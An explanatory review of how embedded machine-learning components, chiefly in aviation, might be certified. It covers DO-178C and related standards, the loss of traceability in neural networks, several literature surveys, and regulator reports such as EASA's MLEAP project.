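# Certifying embedded machine-learning systems: what the surveys find about methods, robustness metrics and safety standards

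## What certification requires of embedded software and why learned models do not fit

In certification, a third party gives written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. An airliner must be certified before it can carry passengers, and the certification must cover the software in the embedded computers that run its flight controls, displays and navigation. The established practice is for engineers to write down what the software must do, write code that does it, and show the authority that the code meets the requirements.

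Learned models do not fit the usual certification process because they take their behaviour from examples, not from rules that someone wrote. Manufacturers are still interested in them because they can handle tasks that are very hard to program by hand, such as finding a runway in a camera image. Since about 2020, several surveys have examined whether machine-learning research offers evidence that an authority could accept in place of the usual kind. The most detailed surveys concern aviation.

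### From the regulation to the standard

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) each publish rules for large aeroplanes, with largely matching paragraph numbers. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* requires every item of installed equipment to be of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function. Paragraph 25.1309 covers safety. In the US version, equipment whose improper functioning would reduce safety must "perform as intended under the airplane operating and environmental conditions". This wording comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that brought the American text closer to the European one. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, summarises the two paragraphs as requiring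 that avionic systems should safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions.

Neither paragraph mentions software. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, applies the rules to software through a means of compliance, which is a method that the authority accepts as showing compliance with a rule. Under EASA's guidance on flight-deck equipment, the applicant proposes an analysis, evaluation or test and receives "certification credit" for it if the agency agrees to count it. The agency expects more rigour as a design becomes more novel, more complex or more tightly integrated with other systems.

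The authorities have accepted in advance a set of industry standards for software and electronics. EASA does this through documents called Acceptable Means of Compliance. AMC 20-115D covers the software standard DO-178C, and AMC 20-152A covers the hardware standard DO-254. A third standard, ARP4754A, covers the development of whole aircraft systems. American and European industry bodies publish these standards jointly, so each also has a European number (DO-178C is also ED-12C). An applicant may propose another method but must persuade the authority that it is good enough.

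The standards follow the way engineers break an aircraft down, from functions to systems to individual items of software or hardware. An authority certifies the aircraft, while engineers call it qualification when they show that a single item conforms to its standard.

### How conventional software earns approval

In a simple made-up example, an aircraft needs a warning for flying low with its landing gear up. System engineers allocate the function to a software item, and the software team writes a requirement that the item raise the alert when height is below 500 feet and the gear is not locked down. The team designs the item, and a programmer writes a line of code with two conditions. Engineers usually draw this workflow as a V, with requirements, design and code running down the left side and integration and testing running up the right, so that each round of tests sits opposite the requirements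 or design it checks.

The testers work from the requirements. They check that the alert sounds when it should and only then. They also enter impossible heights and simulate sensor failures, because DO-178C calls for software that keeps working correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions.

Then comes a check on the tests themselves. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirement-based tests have exercised. The strictest form is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the testers must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The gear warning needs three tests:

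- low with the gear up, which raises the alert;
- low with the gear down, which does not;
- high with the gear up, which does not.

Comparing the first case with each of the others shows that each condition affects the decision, so the remaining combination does not need to be tested. For a decision with *n* independent conditions, as few as *n* + 1 tests can be enough, whereas testing every combination would take 2ⁿ.

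Coverage also catches code that should not be there. Suppose a programmer left in a branch that silences the alert while a maintenance flag is set. No requirement mentions the flag, so no requirement-based test enters the branch, and the coverage report shows the branch as unexecuted. The team must either write the missing requirement or delete the branch.

Traceability is the documented link, in both directions, between each requirement and the code that implements it. An assessor can follow these links to check that every requirement has been implemented and that every line of code serves a requirement. The developer uses them to argue that the software does what the requirements specify and nothing else, and that argument depends on people being able to read the code.

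### More evidence where failure costs more

How much of this work a developer must do depends on what a failure could cause. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, describes the procedure. Before settling the system's architecture, developers carry out a functional hazard assessment to determine how serious the loss of each function would be. The severity determines a Development Assurance Level, from E (no effect on safety) to A (catastrophic). The table lists the three most serious classes, with the FAA's definitions of severity and probability and the coverage that DO-178C requires at each level.

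| Failure condition | Effect | How often it may occur | Usual level | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload, possibly injuries | Several times in the total life of a number of aircraft of the type | C | Every statement |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a relatively small number of people | A few times in the total life of all aircraft of the type | B | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
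| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | Not expected in the total life of all aircraft of the type | A | As for level B, plus MC/DC |

The probability column applies to the failure condition as a whole and suits things that break at random, such as pumps and circuit boards. A software mistake, by contrast, is present from the first flight and shows up whenever certain inputs trigger it. The standards therefore require a disciplined development process, stricter at higher levels, which gives confidence that few dangerous mistakes remain. Delseny and colleagues call this process-based certification and count most current standards as examples of it.

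The assurance level a component needs also depends on the system's architecture. Under paragraph 25.1309, no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition, and a designer who backs up one component with an independent one may be able to develop the first to a lower assurance level. A component whose own evidence is weak may therefore be acceptable in some cases, provided that something else on board can catch its errors.

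### Industrial machines and cars

Other industries have similar requirements but different legal arrangements. IEC 61508, from around 1998, is the general international standard for safety-related electrical, electronic and programmable systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Both set stricter requirements for higher risks. Delseny and colleagues point out that car equipment has no separate certification. The vehicle model needs approval, and manufacturers adopt standards such as ISO 26262 voluntarily. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, but a perception system can misread a scene even when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers such cases. Its users classify driving scenarios as known or unknown and safe or unsafe, and try to reduce the unsafe ones, including those nobody has thought of. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues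 (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, found this approach relevant to machine learning, since a model can work as trained but not as intended. However, they found no strict criteria in the standard for known weaknesses of learned models. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examined how they might adapt the software process requirements of ISO 26262 to machine learning.

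### What a learned model is

Vidot and colleagues use a runway detector as an example. A forward-facing camera on the aircraft takes images during the approach, and the software has to find the runway in each one.

In supervised learning, developers collect images and label each one with the correct location of the runway. They choose a type of model with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program repeatedly runs the model on the images, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

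For images, the model is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and another number called a bias, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets all the weights and biases, which are called parameters. A large network can have many millions of them.

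Developers split the data into a training set, a validation set for tuning choices such as the size of the network, and a test set for measuring the result. If the result is too poor, they go back to the data or the design. When they are satisfied, they freeze the model so that its parameters no longer change. Other engineers then convert the frozen model to run on the aircraft's computer. Both Vidot and colleagues and Delseny and colleagues confine themselves to supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, as a reasonable first step. This also removes the most obvious objection, that the model could go on learning in flight and no longer match what the authority examined.

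### The assumptions that learning breaks

Even with that restriction, Vidot and colleagues find gaps in the standards under the headings of specifiability, traceability and unintended behaviour.

Specifiability is the extent to which engineers can describe a system correctly and completely in a list of requirements. "Find the runway" is clear enough as a system requirement, but it is hard to refine into requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code. Runways differ in width, surface and markings. They can be wet, snow-covered, half in shadow or lit from behind, and the camera has its own biases. Vidot and colleagues doubt that text or conventional modelling could capture all of this, and describe the use of millions of images as a bet that the data will complete the requirements.

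Developers of a learned component have to define its operational design domain (ODD), the range of operating and environmental conditions in which it is meant to work. For the detector, the ODD might give the distances and angles of the approach, the times of day, the minimum visibility and the kinds of runway. Developers then have to show that the images represent that domain correctly and sufficiently. Engineers can write down and debate an ODD, so the function can be partly specified. But a list of conditions is much less precise than the 500 feet in the gear warning, and nobody has a finished method for specifying the rest of the function. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins, 2025) is a recent survey devoted entirely to the subject.

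The loss of traceability is more clear-cut. The frozen detector contains weights, and no weight implements a requirement. An engineer can read a weight's value but cannot say what the weight is for or what would go wrong without it. The code that runs the network is easy to trace, but it consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and a single image will exercise nearly every line. Coverage can therefore be excellent while giving the assessor almost no information about the detector, since the same code with other weights would recognise different objects. Researchers have proposed substitutes for MC/DC that look at the network's units instead of lines of code, but activating a unit in a test does not link it to a requirement.

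Without traceability, developers also lose their argument that the software does nothing beyond its requirements. Vidot and colleagues conclude that the usual activities cannot guarantee the absence of unintended behaviour in a learned item, and they trace the risk to causes such as mislabelled or biased data and inadequate training. If nearly all the training images show runways bordered by grass, for example, the detector may come to rely on the grass, and a reviewer would not discover this by reading the code.

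Careful work with the data reduces this risk but does not remove it. Delseny and colleagues divide the difference between the function developers want and the one they get into three errors. Approximation error arises because the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the target function exactly, estimation error because the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs, and optimisation error because training may settle on parameters that are good but not the best available. These errors are inherent in the method, so a team can follow every procedure and still have them.

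Tambon and colleagues describe a case close to the runway example. Researchers tested a Boeing neural network for taxiing in a flight simulator. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Clouds and shadows could mislead the network, and it handled intersections badly. After the researchers retrained the network using what they had learned, 86% of runs succeeded and the aircraft left the runway in only 0.5%. These are simulator results for one system, and nobody was proposing to certify it in that state. The researchers had to find its weaknesses by running it, watching it fail and working backwards to a cause, whereas a coverage report would have been enough for the maintenance flag in the gear warning.

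### A sine function, coded and learned

Tambon and colleagues also work through a much smaller example, in which two developers each write a program to compute the sine of a number. The specification is perfect, so anything that goes wrong with the learned version must have another cause.

Developer A codes the first five terms of the standard series:

sin(*x*) ≈ *x* − *x*³/3! + *x*⁵/5! − *x*⁷/7! + *x*⁹/9!

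In testing, the program returns 7.029 for *x* = 6, which must be wrong because a sine lies between −1 and 1. Developer A steps through the calculation and finds that the ninth-power term has grown too large. The error of the series is at most |*x*|¹¹/11!, which is tiny for inputs near zero but grows rapidly for large ones. Since a sine repeats every 2π, the developer fixes the program by shifting each input by a multiple of 2π until it lies between −π and π before applying the series. In that range the bound never exceeds about 0.0074, so the developer can state a worst-case error for every input, rounding aside.

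Developer B trains a small neural network on inputs between −4π and 4π, each labeled with its sine. This program also occasionally returns values beyond 1, and the developer cannot tell from the weights why this happens or what to change. There is also no formula for the error at a given input, because learning theory mostly bounds the average error, and only with some probability. Developer B therefore trains ten networks and treats disagreement among them as a warning sign. Disagreement tends to rise with error, but no theory determines the level at which to reject an answer, and all ten networks can agree on a wrong one. The developer has no evidence at all for inputs outside the interval from −4π to 4π.

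The paper says it exaggerates the contrast, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to Developer B. It does not let Developer B use the fact that a sine repeats, which would have allowed the same shift. Any program that takes a single number as input is also easy to test densely, and Developer B can refuse any input outside the training interval.

Those solutions do not work when the input is an image. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 input values instead of one. No test campaign can cover that input space, and no simple interval separates images that resemble the training data from those that do not. Developer A's approach does not work for images either, because nobody has a formula for what a runway looks like. The coded sine has the advantage because mathematicians supplied a formula and an error bound.

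### Which layer has to change

For models frozen before deployment, Vidot and colleagues expect no change to the regulation itself, because a rule that equipment must perform its intended function safely applies to neural networks too. They place the gap in the standards and in the documents by which authorities accept them. According to Delseny and colleagues, the gap exists because DO-178C, ISO 26262 and their railway counterpart EN 50128 have no objectives for collecting and labelling data or for training a model, the activities that determine what a learned component does. An early joint project of EASA and the company Daedalean, which reported in 2020, examined whether existing guidance could apply to neural networks and adapted the V-shaped workflow into a W-shaped one. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, an undated trade-press article in Military & Aerospace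 Electronics, reports that both the FAA and EASA are working out how to apply established safety principles to learned software without replacing the existing standards. Industry bodies are meanwhile drafting a dedicated standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Until an authority accepts this or a similar standard, applicants have no agreed way to show that a learned component such as a runway detector satisfies the regulation.

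## The academic surveys: how they were made and what they found

Four academic surveys, made in two different ways, cover much of the research that might help with certification. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, and Tambon and colleagues carried out systematic literature reviews. In a systematic review, researchers fix their search terms and selection rules first, apply them to several databases, and report how many papers remain after each step. Readers can then see how much work exists on a topic and repeat the search.

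Vidot and colleagues wrote a narrative survey that identifies the problems learned software causes for avionics standards and discusses relevant work, without describing a literature search. In *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (2023), Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues also selected the contributions they considered most important, from a literature they call vast and fragmented.

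### What each group set out to examine

Vidot and colleagues asked which problems hinder the approval of a learned software item and whether published methods already solve them. They identified five promising fields: explainability, adversarial robustness, mathematical proof, data management and development methodology. They examined the first two in detail because learned models are opaque and can change their answers when an input changes slightly. Explainability is the extent to which people can understand why a model produced an output. A model has adversarial robustness if its output stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given input. Their tables compare 19 methods for attacking, defending or verifying a model and 11 for explaining one.

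Vidot and colleagues left out two other topics. One is fitting a trained model into an aircraft computer with limited memory and predictable timing. The other is detecting and handling errors in service, which they regard as a job for the engineers of the surrounding system. They also distinguish their work from a survey by Huang and colleagues, which also grew out of an interest in certifying critical embedded systems. That survey dealt with deep neural networks (networks with many layers), whereas Vidot and colleagues started from aviation rules and included other kinds of model.

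Tambon and colleagues split the question in their title into three: what requirements should apply to a system based on machine learning, how developers can meet them, and what procedures a third party should use to check compliance. They counted research on any of the three as work towards certification, a far broader meaning of the word than an authority's written assurance. Five of their six categories are technical: robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, and safe reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The sixth, direct certification, covers papers that propose an overall certification process. Canadian public funds and four aerospace companies (Thales Canada, Bell Textron Canada, CAE and Bombardier) supported the work.

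Zhang and Li covered only neural networks in control software, for example in cars, aircraft and industrial plants. They collected methods for testing and verifying such software and compared them with IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general industrial safety standard.

The survey by Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues had the widest scope. They too used IEC 61508 as a reference, along with the automotive standard ISO 26262, and covered machinery, robots, railways and cars, with some examples from aviation. They considered AI inside a product, AI that keeps learning in service, and AI that helps engineers develop or test a safety-critical system. Vidot and colleagues ruled out the second of these from the start.

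### From 13,464 search results to 217 papers

Tambon and colleagues searched seven databases for work published between January 2015 and September 2020. Searching for "certification" alone returned research on educational certificates, so they combined terms for machine learning and safety with transport words such as "automotive" and "avionic". They also limited the search to titles, abstracts and keywords where they could, because a full-text search had returned a thesis whose declaration page contained the words "I certify".

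The search returned 13,464 results, 11,912 of them from Google Scholar. Google Scholar shows at most 1,000 results per search, and the team ran two searches for each of six years, so it could have obtained at most 12,000 results there. The total therefore reflects this limit more than the size of the field.

After the team checked the Google Scholar titles and abstracts and removed duplicates, 1,463 papers remained. Two team members then judged each paper independently. Both rejected 1,000 and both accepted 163. They disagreed about the other 300, and after discussion the team accepted 86 of those, leaving 249. On closer reading, the team removed 24 as out of scope and another 12 that scored too low on questions about clarity, method and relevance. It then added four papers that the selected works repeatedly cited, for a total of 217. The team also asked some of the original researchers to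 check its account of their work, and it published its data.

The number of disagreements is high. Two members of the same team, applying the same rules, disagreed on about a fifth of the papers, and more than a third of the 249 came from the disputed group. Deciding whether a paper helps certification evidently takes judgement, and another pair of readers would have chosen a somewhat different sample.

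Zhang and Li's database search supplied only about a third of the papers they reviewed. They searched six digital libraries for work from January 2011 to November 2018, found 950 distinct papers, and cut these to 27. They found another 56 by following up the references in those papers, for a total of 83. The search probably yielded so few because its terms described applications, such as self-driving cars and smart grids, while much of the relevant research concerned neural networks in general. Of the 83 papers, 59 have no particular application, 13 deal with cars and only five with aircraft. Relying on reference lists also favours work that other researchers already cite.

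### The data and models in the experiments

Tambon and colleagues recorded the datasets used in each paper's experiments. Three collections of everyday images dominate. MNIST contains handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, CIFAR contains colour pictures of animals and vehicles at 32 by 32, and ImageNet contains millions of larger photographs in thousands of categories. Only about a fifth of the datasets relate directly to aviation or driving.

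Convenience probably explains the pattern. People can see at once whether a model has read a digit correctly, and experiments on small images run quickly and need little computing power. But an MNIST image has 784 input values and a CIFAR image has 3,072, while the 256-by-256 colour image described earlier has 196,608. A method that works on digits may therefore be far too slow for camera images.

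Apart from the problem of size, MNIST's task of recognising handwritten digits has no hazard assessment and no operating conditions such as weather, approach angle or minimum visibility. Researchers can use MNIST to show that an idea works in principle, but not to practise the steps that an aviation applicant has to carry out, such as deriving requirements from a hazard or showing that the data cover the operational design domain. Tambon and colleagues similarly consider the relevance of these collections to aviation and cars quite limited.

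Several driving datasets appear in the sample, including Cityscapes, which has labelled street scenes from different cities, but none has become the usual choice. In aviation, researchers usually test verification methods on ACAS Xu, which is not strictly a dataset but a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They use it because it is a real safety application and simple enough for experiments to finish in a reasonable time.

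ACAS Xu also has an unusually good specification. Zhang and Li explain that its developers used neural networks to compress a large table of scores, so they could compare the networks with the table. In simulation, the networks performed as correctly as the table. The developers of a runway detector have no such table, so a method that succeeds on ACAS Xu may not work for them.

The papers also varied little in the models they studied. Nearly three-quarters of the 217 papers used neural networks, and a little over 12% studied reinforcement learning. Tambon and colleagues recommend extending safety research to other models, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. These can work as well as deep networks or better on tabular data.

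The breakdown of datasets leaves out any that appeared in three papers or fewer. A set of runway images that one company built for one study would not be included, so the data may be somewhat more varied than the chart shows.

Companies took part in about 40% of the papers Tambon and colleagues reviewed. Roughly 32% were collaborations with universities, which leaves about 8% from companies alone. Tambon and colleagues want more collaboration, partly because companies could supply more realistic data. Zhang and Li found industrial involvement in 47 of the 83 papers they reviewed (56.6%). The two figures do not show a decline because the surveys counted involvement differently. Zhang and Li included any paper with an author from industry or a test on a real industrial system, whereas Tambon and colleagues went by authors' affiliations and explicit industrial grants.

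### Few papers address certification itself

Only 14 of the 217 papers, about 6%, propose a way of certifying a system based on machine learning. Tambon and colleagues found that most of the others solve one specific problem in a general setting. For example, a researcher might prove that small changes to an image do not alter a network's answer. An assessor would still have to work out which requirement the proof helps to meet and how much it counts towards meeting it. The reviewers found almost no detailed case studies, even among the 14.

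The number of such proposals may be higher. Tambon and colleagues excluded research proposals, surveys, and workshop and position papers, any of which could easily have suggested a new certification process. They also assigned most papers to a single category, by main contribution. Their figure is good evidence that full research papers on certification were rare, but weaker evidence of how much people had thought about it.

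Zhang and Li examined the same gap by starting from the standard, IEC 61508-3. They took nine properties that it associates with safe software across four phases of development, and looked for papers that help to achieve each. The table shows how many papers they list for each property and phase. A dash means the property does not belong to that phase.

| Property | Architecture design | Module testing and integration | Integration with electronics | Software verification |
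|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Correctness | 1 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Repeatability | – | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Precisely defined test configuration | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freedom from intrinsic design faults | 10 | – | – | – |
| Understandability | 31 | – | – | – |
| Verifiable and testable design | 2 | – | – | – |
| Fault tolerance | 5 | – | – | – |
| Defence against common cause failure | 0 | – | – | – |

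Eight of the 19 combinations have no papers. The most worrying is probably defence against common cause failure, in which one event makes several components fail together. Developers often run several similar networks side by side to improve accuracy, but these, like Developer B's ten, can all be wrong at once, for instance when a faulty sensor gives them all bad data. Zhang and Li found no method for identifying such failures or defending against them.

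The zeros for test configuration, which concerns how precisely a test procedure is defined, are less informative. Zhang and Li acknowledge that this property was outside the scope of the papers they selected.

Understandability has the most papers in the table, with 31. Of these, 19 explain individual decisions and six visualise the inner layers of a network, but Zhang and Li consider neither kind meaningful for safety assurance. Only the other six try to show a network's general logic, for instance by approximating it with a decision tree, and most such methods had been applied only to small networks with image inputs or to specific models. Most of the ten papers on intrinsic design faults deal with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Zhang and Li point out that a network that resists them may still have other faults.

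Their overall conclusion is nevertheless that the activities in IEC 61508-3 are still valid for neural networks, although most of them need new techniques. Vidot and colleagues similarly expect to keep the regulation and change the standards beneath it.

### Where the surveys agree and disagree

All four groups found that developers had no accepted way to get machine-learning systems approved. In 2021 Tambon and colleagues reported that no certification method existed for machine-learning software. In 2023 Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues wrote that there were still no generally accepted approaches, methods and tools for developing safety-critical systems based on AI. Zhang and Li found no strong connections between the research methods and the safety standards.

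This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be, because the surveys cover much of the same literature. The two systematic reviews overlap for the years 2015 to 2018, and all four surveys cite Reluplex, a tool for proving properties of neural networks that its developers tested on ACAS Xu.

One apparent exception to the general finding is a railway interlocking, the system that prevents conflicting train movements. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues, citing work from 1991, report that engineers have already used AI in an interlocking at the highest integrity level in IEC 61508. Their definition of AI includes optimisation algorithms as well as learned models, and the interlocking used an optimisation algorithm. It also used a safety bag, a separate monitor that checks each output and blocks unsafe ones. The monitor is the safety function in this design, so the algorithm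 itself does not have to comply with the standard. Because the system's safety depends on this architecture, the example does not help an applicant who wants a neural network approved on its own evidence.

The surveys disagree most sharply over formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has a stated property. Vidot and colleagues are hopeful because authorities already know these methods, which developers have long used to demonstrate conformity, and because a proof could replace a great deal of testing. If verification is the most expensive part of development, as they assume, the savings would be large.

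The other surveys are more cautious. Zhang and Li found that most methods worked only for certain types and sizes of network, and cited one that could handle no more than three layers and 64 inputs. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues accept formal verification for automatic systems with well-defined rules. They doubt that it can work generally for more autonomous systems, because engineers cannot easily write down all the rules and there are too many possible situations.

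The two sides even differ over the same tool, DLV, which searches exhaustively for altered versions of an image that a network misclassifies. Vidot and colleagues call it scalable because its developers ran it on networks with more than 100 million parameters. Zhang and Li call the search time-consuming, especially for larger images. Both descriptions can be true because the number of parameters measures the size of the network and is a poor guide to how many altered images DLV has to check. DLV's guarantee covers only the region around the image and the kinds of alteration that the user specifies.

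Tambon and colleagues make a more basic objection that nobody can verify a property without first stating it formally. In their view, only robustness properties had been stated rigorously enough to obtain strong guarantees. Vidot and colleagues concede the premise, noting that users must express a property in the form the tool expects. A developer can define "the answer stays the same for every image within this distance" in one line, but nobody can yet do the same for "find the runway". The hopeful view is therefore reasonable for robustness around particular inputs, but none of the surveys justifies extending it to the whole intended function.

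Tambon and colleagues are more concerned about the separation between fields. Most researchers work on robustness, uncertainty or explainability alone, but a certified system would need all three, and success in one field can give a false impression of another. For example, developers may add one detector for inputs unlike the training data and another for deliberately altered inputs, but one reviewed study showed that an input of both kinds can fool both detectors. Joint study of these fields is therefore central to Tambon and colleagues' research agenda. Vidot and colleagues treat robustness and explainability in separate chapters and do not examine how the two interact.

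### What the dates and exclusions hide

Zhang and Li covered papers up to November 2018, and most of the papers that Tambon and colleagues collected date from 2019 and 2020. Research from those two years may therefore have filled some of the gaps that appear as zeros in the table. Tambon and colleagues' coverage ends in September 2020, so the shares they report for MNIST and neural networks may be quite wrong today.

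The surveys by Vidot and colleagues and by Tambon and colleagues exclude hardware, so they offer little to an engineer worried about radiation corrupting a calculation on the aircraft's computer. Zhang and Li included work on hardware and found 11 papers on making networks tolerate hardware and software failures, though the hardware tests covered only certain types of error. Tambon and colleagues also left out security, which they regard as an issue for all software.

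Their sample contains no language datasets either. They attribute this to the scarcity of safety-critical uses for language processing, yet Vidot and colleagues list speech-to-text among the functions that aircraft makers are considering. A system that transcribes radio messages may need quite different evidence from a camera system, and these surveys offer little about that evidence.

A systematic review of published papers also misses work that companies don't publish. A manufacturer that has agreed with a certification authority on what evidence is acceptable for one component has little reason to publish the details. Even if the surveys find no complete worked example in the open literature, an unpublished one may exist.

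*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers automated driving and the hazards within the scope of ISO 21448. This subject is narrower, so the review cannot directly confirm or contradict the earlier figures on datasets, models or direct certification.

The finding that no standard existed is easier to check, at least for aviation. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), ED-324/ARP6983 was still a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December.

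## Reports from regulators, industry groups and the US National Academies

The academic surveys examine what published research could offer to certification. Manufacturers, authorities and public advisory bodies have also written reviews. They have more at stake, because many of them will have to produce certification evidence or decide whether to accept it.

Manufacturers want an affordable route to approval. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give perception in poor visibility and flight-path prediction as examples of tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily handle or that machine learning can handle more efficiently. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would sell the resulting products.

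Authorities want safety to stay at its present level. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires anyone who wants to use AI in aviation to show first that it is safe. The FAA's 2024 presentation *AI Work Progress in Air Safety* adds the working principles of using as much of the existing regulation as possible and introducing AI in small steps while learning from experience.

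### Seven challenges and ten research gaps

Delseny and colleagues wrote their 2021 white paper for DEEL, a French-Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning. The group included engineers from Airbus, Safran, Thales, Renault, Continental and the French railway SNCF, and specialists from public research institutes and the French defence procurement agency. They wanted to help certification and machine-learning specialists understand each other's problems and to give researchers precise questions to work on. They considered systems at every level of criticality but left out cybersecurity and most hardware and software implementation questions.

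They identified seven main challenges. Four years later, an expert committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, examined similar problems in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The report also covers cars, medical devices and industrial robots, and lists ten research gaps. The table pairs each gap with the challenge it most resembles, though some matches are loose.

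| Challenge in the white paper | Meaning | Closest research gaps in the National Academies report |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic assessment | Estimating how likely the model is to be wrong | 6: representing uncertainty about complex outputs; 7: calibrating that uncertainty; 10: metrics for particular scenarios and tasks |
| Resilience | Keeping the system safe when the model fails | 9: evaluating whole systems throughout their life |
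| Specifiability | Describing the intended function correctly and completely | 1: tools for specifying data requirements and collecting the data |
| Data quality and representativeness | Having sound data that match the conditions of use | 2: benchmark datasets for safety-critical tasks |
| Explainability | Understanding why the model gave an output | 4: preventing or detecting reliance on non-causal relationships; 5: explanation methods that scale |
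| Robustness | Coping with abnormal or altered inputs | 3: learning algorithms for varying scenarios |
| Verifiability | Showing that the model meets its requirements | 8: verification methods that scale, and new approaches |

Every challenge from 2021 still had at least one corresponding open gap in 2025. Research may have progressed in the meantime, since a committee writing a research agenda will list what remains to be done.

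The industrial list is broader than the academic ones. The five technical categories that Tambon and colleagues used do not include specifiability, data quality or resilience. Vidot and colleagues did not examine data management or in-service errors in detail. An applicant cannot leave out any of these topics, because the authority certifies the whole aircraft.

Delseny and colleagues also explain why manufacturers do not just choose a model that is easier to analyse. Linear models have good mathematical properties and are easy to interpret, but they perform poorly on complex problems. Random forests, which Tambon and colleagues recommend for further study, are inefficient on inputs as large as images. Neural networks handle such inputs well but need many parameters and heavy computation.

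### Performance targets for three aviation tasks

EASA had some of the methods tested in MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a project that ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with a budget of €1,457,400, according to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*. The European Union funded the project, and three organisations carried it out. The French national testing laboratory LNE studied data, the Airbus subsidiary Airbus Protect studied generalisation, and the software company Numalis studied robustness, according to Numalis' *MLEAP project*. They looked for means of compliance for learning assurance, EASA's term for planned activities that give confidence in a model by controlling its data, training and verification.

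Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024), in *MLEAP*, describe three tasks, each with its own target:

- transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a word error rate of 10% whatever the noise, accent or speed of speech;
- finding dents and lightning damage in images of aircraft, with 95% accuracy;
- reproducing the lookup tables of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system completely.

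They used models and data from Airbus and open sources. The executive summary assesses the methods but does not report how close the models came to these targets.

An assessor would learn rather little from the targets alone. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. At 10%, a ten-word instruction contains one error on average, but a wrong digit in an altitude matters far more than a missing "please". Similarly, two inspection models might each find 95 of 100 damaged spots, but one might miss five shallow dents and the other five lightning strikes. Galibert and colleagues therefore want developers to analyse the errors in the remaining 5% and ask whether monitoring in the surrounding system can handle them.

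The National Academies committee proposes benchmark datasets that each divide a task into scenarios and state how much harm could result in each scenario. Developers would then have to keep the risk, meaning harm multiplied by probability, below a set limit for a range of possible mixes of scenarios.

Suppose a runway detector fails on 0.1% of approaches in clear weather and 5% in fog. At an airport with fog on 1% of approaches, it fails on about 0.15% of all approaches. At an airport with fog on 20%, the same detector fails on about 1.08%, roughly seven times as often. A single accuracy figure from the first airport would be badly misleading at the second. The committee found few public datasets for safety-critical applications, so researchers can rarely test a method in the way the committee proposes.

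### Measuring whether the data are good enough

NASA's *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines a dataset as complete if it sufficiently covers the operational design domain, and as representative if it reflects the characteristics of that domain in their true proportions. The report's 14 contributors all worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, some for the contractor KBR, and wrote it to help the FAA and the industry groups that draft standards.

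The MLEAP team identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and reviewed more than 80 references. It then tried the most relevant methods on small practice datasets, on larger ones and finally on the aviation tasks.

No tool isolated even a subset of these factors. Most tools were designed for another purpose, such as measuring how similar two samples are, so an expert must work out what their results imply about the dataset. The methods produced results for tables of numbers and for images, but experiments on speech gave no helpful results. Galibert and colleagues nevertheless call the results encouraging, because they had to dismiss only a few methods. They recommend using several methods together, since none was enough alone.

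The two properties can also conflict. Suppose one approach in a thousand ends at a snow-covered runway. A representative set of 10,000 images would contain only ten with snow, probably too few for the detector to learn from. Adding another thousand would give the detector enough examples, but the dataset would no longer reflect real operations. Galibert and colleagues want developers to use the operational design domain to set the balance, and to document and justify it. A test set with the same excess of snow images would also give a misleading overall error rate, unless the developers corrected for the proportions.

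MLEAP therefore gives an applicant a starting point for arguing that the data are adequate, but no accepted way to measure adequacy. The gap is widest for transcription systems, which Galibert and colleagues consider much less well covered than classifiers. The academic surveys also offered little on language.

### Bounds that work for moderately sized networks

Airbus Protect examined generalisation bounds, which are statistical limits on the gap between measured error and error on unseen data. Each bound holds with a stated probability. If a detector is wrong on 2% of the measured images and the bound is one percentage point, then with that probability its error on new images is at most 3%. This assumes that the new images come from the same distribution as the measured ones. A bound of 98 points would be useless here, because it would only limit the error to 100%.

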